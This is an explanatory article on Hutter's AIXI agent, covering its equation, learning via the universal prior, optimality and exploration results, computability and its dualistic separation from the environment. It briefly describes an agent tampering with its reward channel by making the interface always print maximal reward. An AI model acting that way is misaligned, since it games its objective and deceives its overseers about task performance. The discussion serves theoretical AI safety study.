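# AIXI as a dualistic agent: the agent-environment boundary, self-modification and the reward signal

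## What AIXI is and why it was proposed

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns from experience how they behave, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and described it at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The name spells out Hutter's original label, AIξ, in which the Greek letter xi stands for the agent's beliefs about the world. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its definition is precise enough for researchers to prove theorems about how such an agent would behave, including how it would treat the source of its own reward.

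### The loop of action and percept

A program could play chess through a text interface. It types a move, such as e2e4, and then receives a line of text with the opponent's reply, followed by a number. The number is 1 if the program has just won, −1 if it has just lost or typed an illegal move (which ends the game), and 0 otherwise. Then the program types its next move.

Hutter describes every task in this form. The *agent* is whatever sends actions, here the chess program. The *environment* is everything on the other side of the interface: the opponent, the board, the rules, and whatever computes the number. After each action, the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an *observation* (the text) and a *reward* (the number). The *history* is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including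 those of chess games that are never played.

In this model the environment's response may depend on the whole history. For example, a chess opponent who noticed a player's bad habit three games ago can exploit it today. Many standard learning methods assume instead that the present situation contains all the information that matters for what comes next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives this assumption as one reason those methods work only in restricted settings.

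The agent's goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards over its lifetime, which in the simplest version is a fixed, large number of cycles. Learning to do this from the rewards alone is *reinforcement learning*. The chess program receives a number for how the game went, not a list of good moves, so if it loses, it has to work out which of its forty moves caused the loss.

Except for the reward, the agent and the environment are symmetric, since each reads symbols and writes symbols back. Hutter breaks the symmetry on purpose because humans will eventually be the environment that such a machine deals with and, he writes, "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

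### What Hutter set out to do

Hutter thought nobody had properly stated the problem of artificial intelligence. With unlimited computing power, he argues, chess would be trivial, because a machine could search every line of play to the end. Driving a car or surviving in nature would not be trivial, because nobody has written down exactly what those problems are. He offers AIXI, the agent that would solve the general problem best, as a definition of that problem.

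Such a definition is difficult because the designer of a general agent doesn't know in advance what goal the agent will have to pursue or what environment it will be in. The reward deals with the unknown goal. Nothing inside the chess program refers to checkmate, and the same program could be used for backgammon by connecting it to an interface that gives rewards for different things.

The unknown environment is harder. Hutter assumes only that it is computable. A *program* is a finite list of instructions, which can always be written as a string of zeros and ones, and a *computable function* is one whose output some program can calculate from its input. An environment is computable if some program can take the agent's actions as input and output the environment's percepts, or their probabilities where chance is involved. A chess engine with a scorekeeper attached is one example. It is less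 certain whether the physical world is computable. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter argues that modern physics gives strong evidence that it is, at least in the relevant respects. Most researchers accept this, though the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that understanding consciousness may require physics that no program can compute.

Hutter combined two existing theories, each of which solved half of the remaining problem. The first, sequential decision theory, is the mathematics of choosing a series of actions whose effects unfold over time. It gives the best policy for an agent that knows how likely each percept is after each history, and Hutter says this part is not new. In chess against a perfect opponent, that policy is minimax, which means choosing the move that leaves you best off after the opponent's best reply, and so on to the end of the game. The second is Ray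 Solomonoff's general method, from the 1960s, for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from an unknown source. This method learns but does not act, so Hutter proposed extending its predictions to an environment that reacts to actions, and using them wherever decision theory requires the true probabilities.

### Learning by weighing programs

Solomonoff's method rests on Bayesian updating, a rule for changing beliefs based on evidence. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses and assigns each a probability. When new evidence arrives, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how probable the evidence was under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the chess program considers two kinds of opponent equally likely, one that answers e2e4 with e7e5 eight times in ten and one that does so twice in ten. The program plays e2e4, sees e7e5, and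 now considers the first kind four times as likely as the second. A hypothesis under which e7e5 was impossible would drop to zero probability and stay there regardless of later evidence.

The rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to consider or how much to believe each one at the start. Solomonoff and Hutter consider every program that could serve as the environment. This set is AIXI's *hypothesis class*, and Hutter connects it with Epicurus's maxim to keep every explanation that fits the evidence. They set the starting beliefs by following Ockham's razor, which favours simple explanations, and they measure simplicity by the length of the program. A program of length *l* bits gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus *l*, which is also the chance of producing that exact program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than its rival starts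 with about a thousandth of its rival's weight. These starting weights are called the *universal prior*.

The preference for short programs lets the agent generalise. After a hundred games of chess, many programs are consistent with everything the agent has seen. Some simply store the record of those games, so they must be about as long as the record. A program that contains the rules of chess and a way of choosing the opponent's moves stays the same length however many games it has to account for. As the history grows, the agent gives more weight to programs of this second kind, which are also the ones that make useful predictions about game 101.

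Solomonoff proved that if the true source is computable, the method's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and their total squared error stays below a finite bound even over an endless future. That bound is proportional to the length of the shortest program that describes the source, so the method can predict poorly for longer in a complicated world than in a simple one. Given the digits of pi, it soon predicts each next digit with high confidence.

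Acting is harder than predicting, because an agent learns only about the actions it tries. Hutter shows this with a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly picks 0 or 1 and wants the result to be as small as possible. Each option has a fixed result of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. Suppose the agent picks 0 and gets a 2. The untried option has an expected result of 2.5, so an agent that cares only about its next result will keep picking 0 forever. Trying the other option once gives a result that is half a point worse on average, but there is a one in four chance that it reveals a 1, which would improve every later result by one point. The trial is therefore worthwhile on average if more than two rounds follow. A predictor never faces this choice, because it sees the next digit whatever it guessed. AIXI plans over its whole remaining lifetime, so it chooses such experiments by the same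 calculation as all its other actions.

Hutter also describes how he expects AIXI to learn chess when the only rewards come at the end of each game. At first it loses every game, mostly through illegal moves. Since these bring an immediate loss, it quickly learns which moves are legal, which covers most of the rules. Next it learns to recognise lost positions, then the positions that lead to them, so its defeats take longer. Hutter considers lasting 20, 30 or 40 moves against a master already an achievement. Eventually it wins by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that mating the opponent might bring a positive reward. From then on it plays minimax and beats every grandmaster, and it can do even better against a flawed opponent by exploiting the flaws. Hutter says this argument is informal, and he allows that one number per game may be too little to learn from in a realistic time.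 He suggests adding a teacher who rewards roughly the better half of the agent's moves, penalises the rest, and raises the standard as the agent improves.

### An ideal that no computer can run

AIXI is *incomputable*, meaning that no program can work out its actions exactly. To weigh its hypotheses, the agent would have to find out which of infinitely many programs reproduce the history so far. Some of those programs keep running without producing their next percept, and no general method can determine whether they ever will. A computer can at best approach AIXI's choice through longer and longer calculation, and it cannot tell when it has reached that choice.

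Hutter addressed AIXI's incomputability early on with AIXI*tl*, a computable variant that he showed to be at least as good, in a sense he defines, as any other agent with program length *l* and computing time *t* per cycle. It takes on the order of *t* times 2 to the power of *l* steps. For programs of only 100 bits, the second factor is already about 10 to the power of 30, so the variant solves the problem in principle but is no more usable than the original. *The AIXI Architecture*, by Bringsjord and Govindarajulu in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the agent to an ideal scientist who narrows down the possible worlds, and calls the model "far from being a blueprint for a solution". Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) takes a similar view, describing AIXI as closer to a theory or a formal definition than to an algorithm.

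Cruder approximations of AIXI can be run. The best known considers a much smaller class of environments and samples possible futures at random, whereas AIXI would examine them all. By 2012 it had learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. These results are modest, and AIXI's proponents do not credit the theory with driving AI progress since then.

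AIXI's proponents value it as a standard of comparison. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats it as the upper limit of machine intelligence. Most of the team behind that paper works at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The paper measures intelligence by the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. On that scale it places human-level AI first, then superintelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms large organisations of human experts at virtually everything. AIXI is at the top, and real systems can approach it but never reach it. The paper compares the theory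 to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern combustion engine.

How much the limit tells us about real machines depends on how the score averages over environments. The score weights environments the same way AIXI's own prior does, so AIXI comes out on top more or less by construction. Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised system can beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, and they acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in this one. The choice of prior also matters. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI with a bad prior may never come to act optimally in its actual environment. Since AIXI is a way of learning, the fair comparison is with a modern system's design and training procedure together. A comparison with a finished language model would require first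 giving AIXI the same training data.

AIXI is useful for studying motive because it pursues only reward. It cannot alter itself, because its actions have no effect on the rule that selects them. But its actions do affect the environment, which supplies its reward. A chess agent that found a way to make the interface print 1 as its reward after every move would collect far more reward than one that kept winning games.

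## How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter writes AIXI's rule for finding the action with the highest expected total reward in one line. The action at step *k* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and their subscripts give the step. The agent's last step is *m*. *U* is a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program. The letter *q* stands for a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.

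### Reading the equation from the inside outwards

The innermost sum, on the far right, includes every program that would return exactly the percepts in one complete sequence, from step 1 to step *m*, if it received the actions in that sequence. The first *k* − 1 steps are the agent's actual history, so a program that gets any past percept wrong contributes nothing. The remaining steps are one possible future. Each included program adds its weight, $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the sum measures how strongly the universal prior supports that future, given the past.

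In this form of the equation, AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that fail to reproduce the history. The ratio between two surviving programs' weights never changes. AIXI can still model chance, such as a chess opponent who answers e2e4 with e7e5 eight times in ten, because a program can contain a string of arbitrary bits and use them as coin tosses. One such program exists for every possible string, and together they give each series of replies the right probability. When a reply arrives, AIXI eliminates the programs whose bits led to a different reply, and the total weight of the programs that model each kind of opponent shifts as Bayesian updating requires.

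The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from step *k* to step *m*. Past rewards are left out because no action can change them.

To the left of the bracket, sums over percepts alternate with maxima over actions. The agent can choose the best action, but it has to average over percepts because it doesn't control them. The calculation starts at the last step of the agent's life, *m*, and finds the best action for every history that could lead up to it. It then uses those results to find the best action at step *m* − 1, and so on back to the present. The order matters because the agent sees the percept from step *k* before it chooses its action at step *k* + 1. If all the maxima came before all the sums, the agent would have to fix all its actions in advance and ignore whatever it saw. The "arg max" on the far left returns the best action rather than its value.

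The weights of the surviving programs don't sum to one. Hutter doesn't correct this, because dividing by their sum would scale the value of every action by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged. He regards the horizon, or how far ahead the agent looks, as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. The usual alternative to a fixed last step *m* is to let the agent run forever with *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite.

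### The same agent as a mixture of environments

An equivalent form replaces the innermost sum over programs with a sum over environments that may themselves involve chance. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give it as

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\;\nu(o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m\mid a_1\ldots a_m)$$

Each ν (the Greek letter nu) is an environment, which gives the probability of a series of percepts for any series of actions. *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. The whole sum is the *universal mixture*, the ξ in Hutter's original label AIξ. The two forms express the same idea but need not produce identical numbers, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

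The hypothesis class, written *M*, consists of all "lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures". *Chronological* means that percepts never depend on the agent's future actions. A *semimeasure* is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than one. The shortfall is the chance that no percept comes, for instance because the program generating the environment loops forever. One can read this as the chance that the world ends or the agent dies. Leike and Hutter treat the shortfall mainly as a technical device, while *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies the consequences of reading it as death.

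A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can print a series of rising lower bounds that approach it, even if there is no way to compute how close they are. The universal mixture is lower semicomputable because a computer could run all programs side by side and add each program's weight to a total when that program produced the right percepts. The total would never fall, but nobody could rule out that a program still running would add to it later.

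Since the mixture meets all three conditions, it belongs to the class. AIXI can therefore plan as if it faced a single environment with known probabilities, although that environment is an average over every environment it considers possible.

### An example with two programs

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to one. The agent has two actions, L and R, with these rewards:

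| Action | Under the 3-bit program (0.8) | Under the 5-bit program (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

L gives the same reward under both programs, so choosing it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. R gives a different reward under each, so trying it once reveals which program is true. With only one step left, AIXI picks L.

With two steps left, the agent can start with L. L is then still the better choice, so the total is 1.00. Starting with R brings 0.36 on average in the first step. With probability 0.8 the agent then sees a reward of 0.2, concludes that the 3-bit program is true, and switches to L for 0.5. With probability 0.2 it sees a reward of 1 and stays with R for another 1. The second step therefore brings 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60 on average. Starting with R gives 0.96 in total, which is less than 1.00, so AIXI picks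 L.

With three steps left, the agent can use what it learns from R twice. Starting with R is worth 0.36 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.56. Starting with L brings 0.50 and leaves the two-step problem already solved, which is worth 1.00. The total for L is 1.50, so AIXI picks R.

AIXI tries R even though R will probably be a mistake. Trying R lowers its total reward by 0.3 if the 3-bit program is true, but doubles it from 1.5 to 3 if the 5-bit program is true.

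### What the nested maxima take for granted

The value of 0.60 for each later step depends on the agent making good use of what it has learned. If it repeated R whatever happened, three steps would be worth only 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, and starting with L would be better. The nested maxima rule this out because they require every later action to maximise expected reward with the same weights and the same last step.

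The assumption holds for AIXI when the last step is fixed. At step *k* + 1 the agent solves the same problem it solved in advance at step *k*, so it reaches the same answer. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this *time consistency* and note that an agent loses it if its horizon moves forward with each step. Suppose a prize grows a little at every step until the agent claims it, and the agent can claim it only once. An agent that always looks two steps ahead plans to wait now and claim the larger prize at the next step. At the next step it makes the same plan again, so it never claims the prize.

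Some ways of discounting cause similar trouble. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) identifies which ones do and shows that an agent that knows it will change its mind can still have a rational policy. Such an agent has to predict its own later choices.

### What researchers have proved about AIXI

AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward under its own prior, so no policy has a higher expected reward under that prior. This does not guarantee that AIXI will do well in a particular world.

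The second guarantee extends Solomonoff's result about prediction to an agent that acts. It concerns the squared difference, at each step, between the probabilities that AIXI predicts and the true ones. Veness and colleagues show that, for any computable environment and any series of actions, the expected total of these squared differences over an endless life is at most *K* × ln 2, where *K* is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total stays below 694, so the errors must eventually become negligible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a related result about reward: an agent whose predictions converge strongly enough also comes to estimate correctly how much reward its own policy will earn.

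Both results concern only the history that the agent produces. In the two-program example, an agent that always chose L would predict its reward of 0.5 perfectly and learn nothing about R. Hutter saw this gap in his early work. To show that AIXI's actions become the best ones, he would have needed its predictions to converge also for the actions it does not take.

He also showed that no agent can do well in every environment. Suppose that in one environment, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every later step, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In a second environment, the same two actions have the opposite effects. If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, it has no safe choice, because either action leads to hell in one of them.

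Hutter therefore looked for weaker standards that AIXI could meet. One was *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that, from the first point at which the two act differently, rewards the original policy forever and gives the rival no reward.

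A more useful result applies to narrower sets of environments. Hutter considered a Bayesian agent that plans as AIXI does but whose hypothesis class is one of these sets. If some policy eventually earns as much reward on average as an agent that knew the true environment from the start, then this agent does too. Such policies exist for endlessly repeated games and slot machines with fixed odds, where a mistake loses the agent some reward but never permanently prevents it from getting better rewards.

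### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's prior depends on the choice of the universal machine *U*. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, illustrate the problem with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables and then, for fruit, apples from oranges gives the carrot a probability of one half and each fruit a quarter. A code with one symbol for each object gives all three a probability of one third.

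For pure prediction, the choice of universal machine makes only a limited difference. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines lengthens the programs by at most the translator's length. This changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. A predictor that starts with an odd prior will correct it as it observes more symbols.

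AIXI has no such protection, because its early beliefs determine which actions it tries and therefore which evidence it gets. Leike and Hutter show this with an environment that can be built around any computable policy, however poor. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. They then choose a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program. While the agent follows the policy, the environment makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence counts against it. The agent would have to depart from the policy to discover that the threat is empty, and the expected loss from doing so is too high.

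Leike and Hutter call a prior *dogmatic* if it makes AIXI expect very little reward for departing from a prescribed policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold is set at 0.01. AIXI then expects less than 0.01 per step from any departure, so it follows the prescribed policy as long as it expects more than that from the policy. In one example, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits, and the prescribed policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows it and does worse than it would by tossing a coin. The same construction undermines the Legg-Hutter intelligence score, because for some choices of universal Turing machine, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of machine.

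Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a machine is an unnatural choice, but it is hard to find a general rule that excludes it. One could require that the machine and some ordinary reference machine each be able to run the other's programs with a short translator. A dogmatic machine can meet this requirement if its dogma is simple. With a threshold of 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the translator in the other direction is also short. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use.

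### Why AIXI explores too little

AIXI can also fail to explore with an ordinary prior. Suppose the agent in the two-program example lives forever but values each reward half as much as one that comes a step earlier. All later steps together then count as much as the present one. Trying R is worth 0.36 + 0.60 = 0.96, and choosing L forever is worth 1.00. The agent picks L, learns nothing, and faces the same decision at the next step, so it never tries R. If the 5-bit program is true, the agent earns half the reward it could have earned.

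A more patient agent, one that valued each step at more than about 0.58 of the one before, would try R in this case. But among all computable environments there is always something else left to try, and eventually the agent no longer expects trying it to be worthwhile. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) analyzes an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. This agent has to explore early in its life, but after a failed attempt at step 100 or later, the chance that further exploration will help is too small to justify the reward the agent would give up.

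Hutter conjectured that AIXI would in the long run do as well, on average, as an agent that knew the true environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether any agent could do better. They defined a strong standard, which requires the agent's behaviour to become optimal from some point on, and a weak one, which requires it to become optimal only on average. Under the weak standard, the agent may keep making serious mistakes, but they must become ever rarer.

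For any computable discounting, no agent meets the strong standard in all computable environments. The proof starts with an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. An agent that meets the standard there must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical except that, after that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so its history is the same in both environments and it never finds the better reward.

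Some agents meet the weak standard for certain kinds of discounting, though none of them is computable. Lattimore and Hutter built theirs by adding bursts of exploration to an agent much like AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

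It isn't clear that AIXI is worse off for failing these standards. Both compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position, so an agent that explores its way into an inescapable trap counts as optimal, since nothing it could do there would help. Leike and Hutter object that one agent of this kind has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* argues that meeting even the weak standard dooms an agent. AIXI's caution is sensible if its prior is sensible, which again depends on the choice of machine.

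### Calculating AIXI's choice

AIXI is incomputable and its hypotheses are all programs, so none of them can contain an exact copy of AIXI. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined how incomputable it is. They argue that an ideal agent should at least be *limit computable*, meaning that some program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one. Otherwise, in their view, the ideal would be useless as a guide to practical research.

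Hutter had described AIXI as limit computable. Leike and Hutter proved that it is not if the agent's lifetime is infinite and value is defined as it was originally. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and a program that compares ever better estimates of their values may never find out that they are tied. Leike and Hutter removed this obstacle by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. The other obstacle is that the original definition assumes the agent will survive forever, and no program can determine whether it will. They removed this one by defining value step by step. The resulting, slightly relaxed version of AIXI is limit computable.

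Hutter's computable variant, AIXI*tl*, chooses among candidate policies. Each is a program that outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* admits only programs proven never to overestimate this reward, and at each step it follows the program with the highest estimate.

The Monte Carlo version by Veness and colleagues, which learned to play Pac-Man, gives up such guarantees for speed. The number of action and percept sequences that an exact search must consider grows exponentially with the horizon. With 2 actions and 4 possible percepts, looking 20 steps ahead means about 10 to the power of 18 sequences. Their agent instead samples possible futures, mostly following the actions that have looked best so far. Its hypotheses are simple models that predict the next bit from the most recent ones, and context tree weighting, a data-compression method, lets it average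 over all of them quickly.

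## The separation between AIXI and its environment

AIXI's equation describes two machines that exchange symbols. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) represents the environment as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One tape receives the agent's actions, another outputs observations and rewards, and the rest hold the environment's own calculations. No tape gives the environment access to the agent's calculations.

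Researchers call an agent of this kind *dualistic*, often as if the word stood for a single assumption. It covers at least four:

- AIXI's policy is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it.
- The environment responds to the agent's actions, not to the program or the beliefs behind them.
- The agent remembers its whole history perfectly, and calculation costs it nothing.
- None of the environments that AIXI considers possible contains AIXI.

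An agent can satisfy some of these without the others, and they cause different problems.

### The video-game player

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) mention a common comparison between AIXI and a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

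In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe Alexei, who is playing a video game. For Alexei, the game is a function that turns a series of button presses into a series of images. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing and work out how each would respond to any button presses, so he is uncertain only about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant consider AIXI a good theoretical model of Alexei.

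Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can improve herself but can also break. The world may contain copies of her. Because she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the ones she won't take.

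Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this last difficulty with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose Emmy knows her own program so well that she is certain she will take the five. To calculate the expected value of taking the ten, she has to divide by the probability that she takes it, which is zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a simple agent that looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If this agent takes the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of that statement and takes the five because of it.

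AIXI doesn't have this problem. Soares (2015) notes in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that AIXI can run each program on whatever actions it is considering. What a program does with an action as input doesn't depend on whether AIXI takes that action. The separation is therefore useful because it gives every possible action a well-defined value.

### A policy that no percept can change

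A chess program that has lost a hundred games may play differently than it did at first, but its policy is the same, because the policy specified from the start what to do after that series of losses. Percepts determine which part of the policy applies, but they cannot change the policy.

In AIXI's equation, this assumption appears in the maxima for later steps, which are computed as if the same calculation will determine every later action. The equation has no term for the chance that a different rule will determine some of them, for example because somebody has edited the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues point out that the environment might modify the algorithm of an agent inside it, and the agent might then not take the actions it had planned.

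AIXI plans as if the same formula will choose all its later actions, and observing its own hardware would not change this. Suppose engineers scanned the computer running an approximation of AIXI and fed the readings to the agent as observations. The agent could learn to predict the readings, including how they change when someone damages the computer, but it would still plan under the same assumption. Although AIXI can represent a world that stops sending percepts or stops responding to its actions, it cannot represent one in which its actions still affect the world but a different rule chooses them, so it cannot represent self-modification.

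### An environment that receives only actions

In AIXI's equation, each environment program *q* receives only the actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ. Everitt and colleagues write that the environment "has no other information about the agent". It does not receive the agent's program or beliefs, or the actions the agent would have taken in other circumstances. Two agents that take the same actions therefore receive the same percepts, or percepts with the same probabilities, even if one is AIXI and the other follows a fixed script.

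This is accurate for most chess opponents. Even a player who has studied the program's earlier games uses only its past actions. But an opponent with a copy of the program could run it in advance and see how it would answer each move. That opponent's play would depend on the program's policy, including its answers in positions that never arise.

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A transparent box contains a thousand dollars, and an opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a very reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. With these amounts, agents who take only the opaque box end up richer on average as long as the predictor is right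 more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that milder versions are fairly common, such as when employers try to predict whether an employee will be trustworthy.

Putting Newcomb's problem in AIXI's form requires the probability of each percept given each action, and there are two natural ways to assign these probabilities. One is to say that taking only the opaque box almost always brings a million dollars, while taking both almost always brings a thousand. This favours taking one box and corresponds to *evidential decision theory*, which treats an action as evidence about the state of the world. The other is to fix the chance that the opaque box is full, regardless of the action, and add a thousand dollars if the agent takes both. This favours taking both boxes and corresponds to *causal decision theory*, which counts only what the action brings about. Everitt and colleagues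 conclude that a dualistic model cannot properly formalise Newcomb's problem, because it is not clear which probabilities are right.

Neither description contains a real predictor. In the first, the program sets the box's contents after receiving the agent's action. This works only if the box stays closed until the agent acts. If the agent sees the contents first, they cannot depend on its choice, because percepts in AIXI's model never depend on future actions.

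Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, describes a game in which the reward depends on the agent's uncertainty about its own choice. The agent faces ten closed boxes and assigns a probability to choosing each one. A predictor that knows these probabilities puts a prize in the first box whose probability is 10% or less. The agent can work out which box that is, but by its own probabilities it is at least 90% likely to choose a different one. Hoang uses this game to prove that no agent can guarantee making the choice its own beliefs favour.

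The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because no environment in AIXI's hypothesis class can make rewards depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to take an action. Hoang does not consider this an advantage of AIXI. Other parts of the world can study any agent that is part of the world and exploit what they learn.

### Independent beliefs about policy and environment

The same assumption also has a form in terms of probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. The prior weight of a policy π together with an environment ν is

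$$w(\pi,\nu)=2^{-K(\pi)}\times 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where *K* is again the length of the shortest description. Because the prior is a product of two factors, the agent's beliefs about policy and environment are independent. It is as if someone had tossed coins to write a program for the agent and then tossed new coins to write one for the environment.

When such an agent takes an action, it gives more weight to the policies that made this action likely. This change is the same whichever environment a policy is paired with, so the agent learns about the environment only from percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that when one uses this prior to predict percepts from actions, the beliefs about policy cancel out, leaving AIXI's universal mixture up to a constant factor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves more generally that, with independent beliefs, an agent that plans optimally behaves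 exactly as if it had no beliefs about its own policy.

An example from the same paper shows what such an agent misses. Two exact copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent believes that its copy will cooperate with probability *p* regardless of its own choice, it expects 2*p* points from cooperating and 1 + 2*p* from defecting, so it defects for every value of *p*. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

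A preference for short programs does not by itself imply that the policy and the environment are independent. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and the environment contains a copy of it. A single program for the whole world could store the policy once and use it twice. The factored prior counts those 1,000 bits twice, so it makes this world about 2^1000 times less probable than a prior over single programs would.

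However, linking the two kinds of belief has its own problems. Everitt and colleagues discuss a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. Petting a kitten is evidence of having the parasite but does not cause the infection. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence may refuse to pet the kitten to avoid evidence that it is infected, while an agent that considers only the effects of petting would pet the kitten and enjoy it.

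AIXI's disadvantage may also shrink with experience. If the two copies play many rounds, their moves always match, and AIXI may come to favour a program in which the other player copies its move. It would then cooperate, but with the wrong explanation of why the moves match.

### Perfect memory and free calculation

AIXI's equation uses the entire history from the first step, without gaps or errors. It also has no variable for the time or energy a calculation takes, and the environment waits until the agent has acted. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists perfect memory, giant computational resources and the inability to modify itself among AIXI's unrealistic assumptions.

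Soares uses the Heating Up game to show the problem with assuming that calculation has no physical effects. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one prize in the normal way, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute but very hard to invert. The box also has a thermometer, and it destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. An agent that overheats while working out how to open the box gets nothing, even if it then gives up and asks for a single prize.

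The result depends on both the agent's decision and how the agent reached it. No program that receives only actions can describe such a game. Whether a real agent could win all ten prizes would depend on its hardware, which AIXI's model doesn't include.

### No hypothesis contains AIXI

Every environment in AIXI's hypothesis class is lower semicomputable, which means a program can approach its probabilities from below. AIXI's own policy is not lower semicomputable, so no environment in the class can contain an exact copy of AIXI. Even the relaxed version that Leike and Hutter proved to be limit computable is not lower semicomputable, because the program that approximates it may have to revise its estimates both up and down. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

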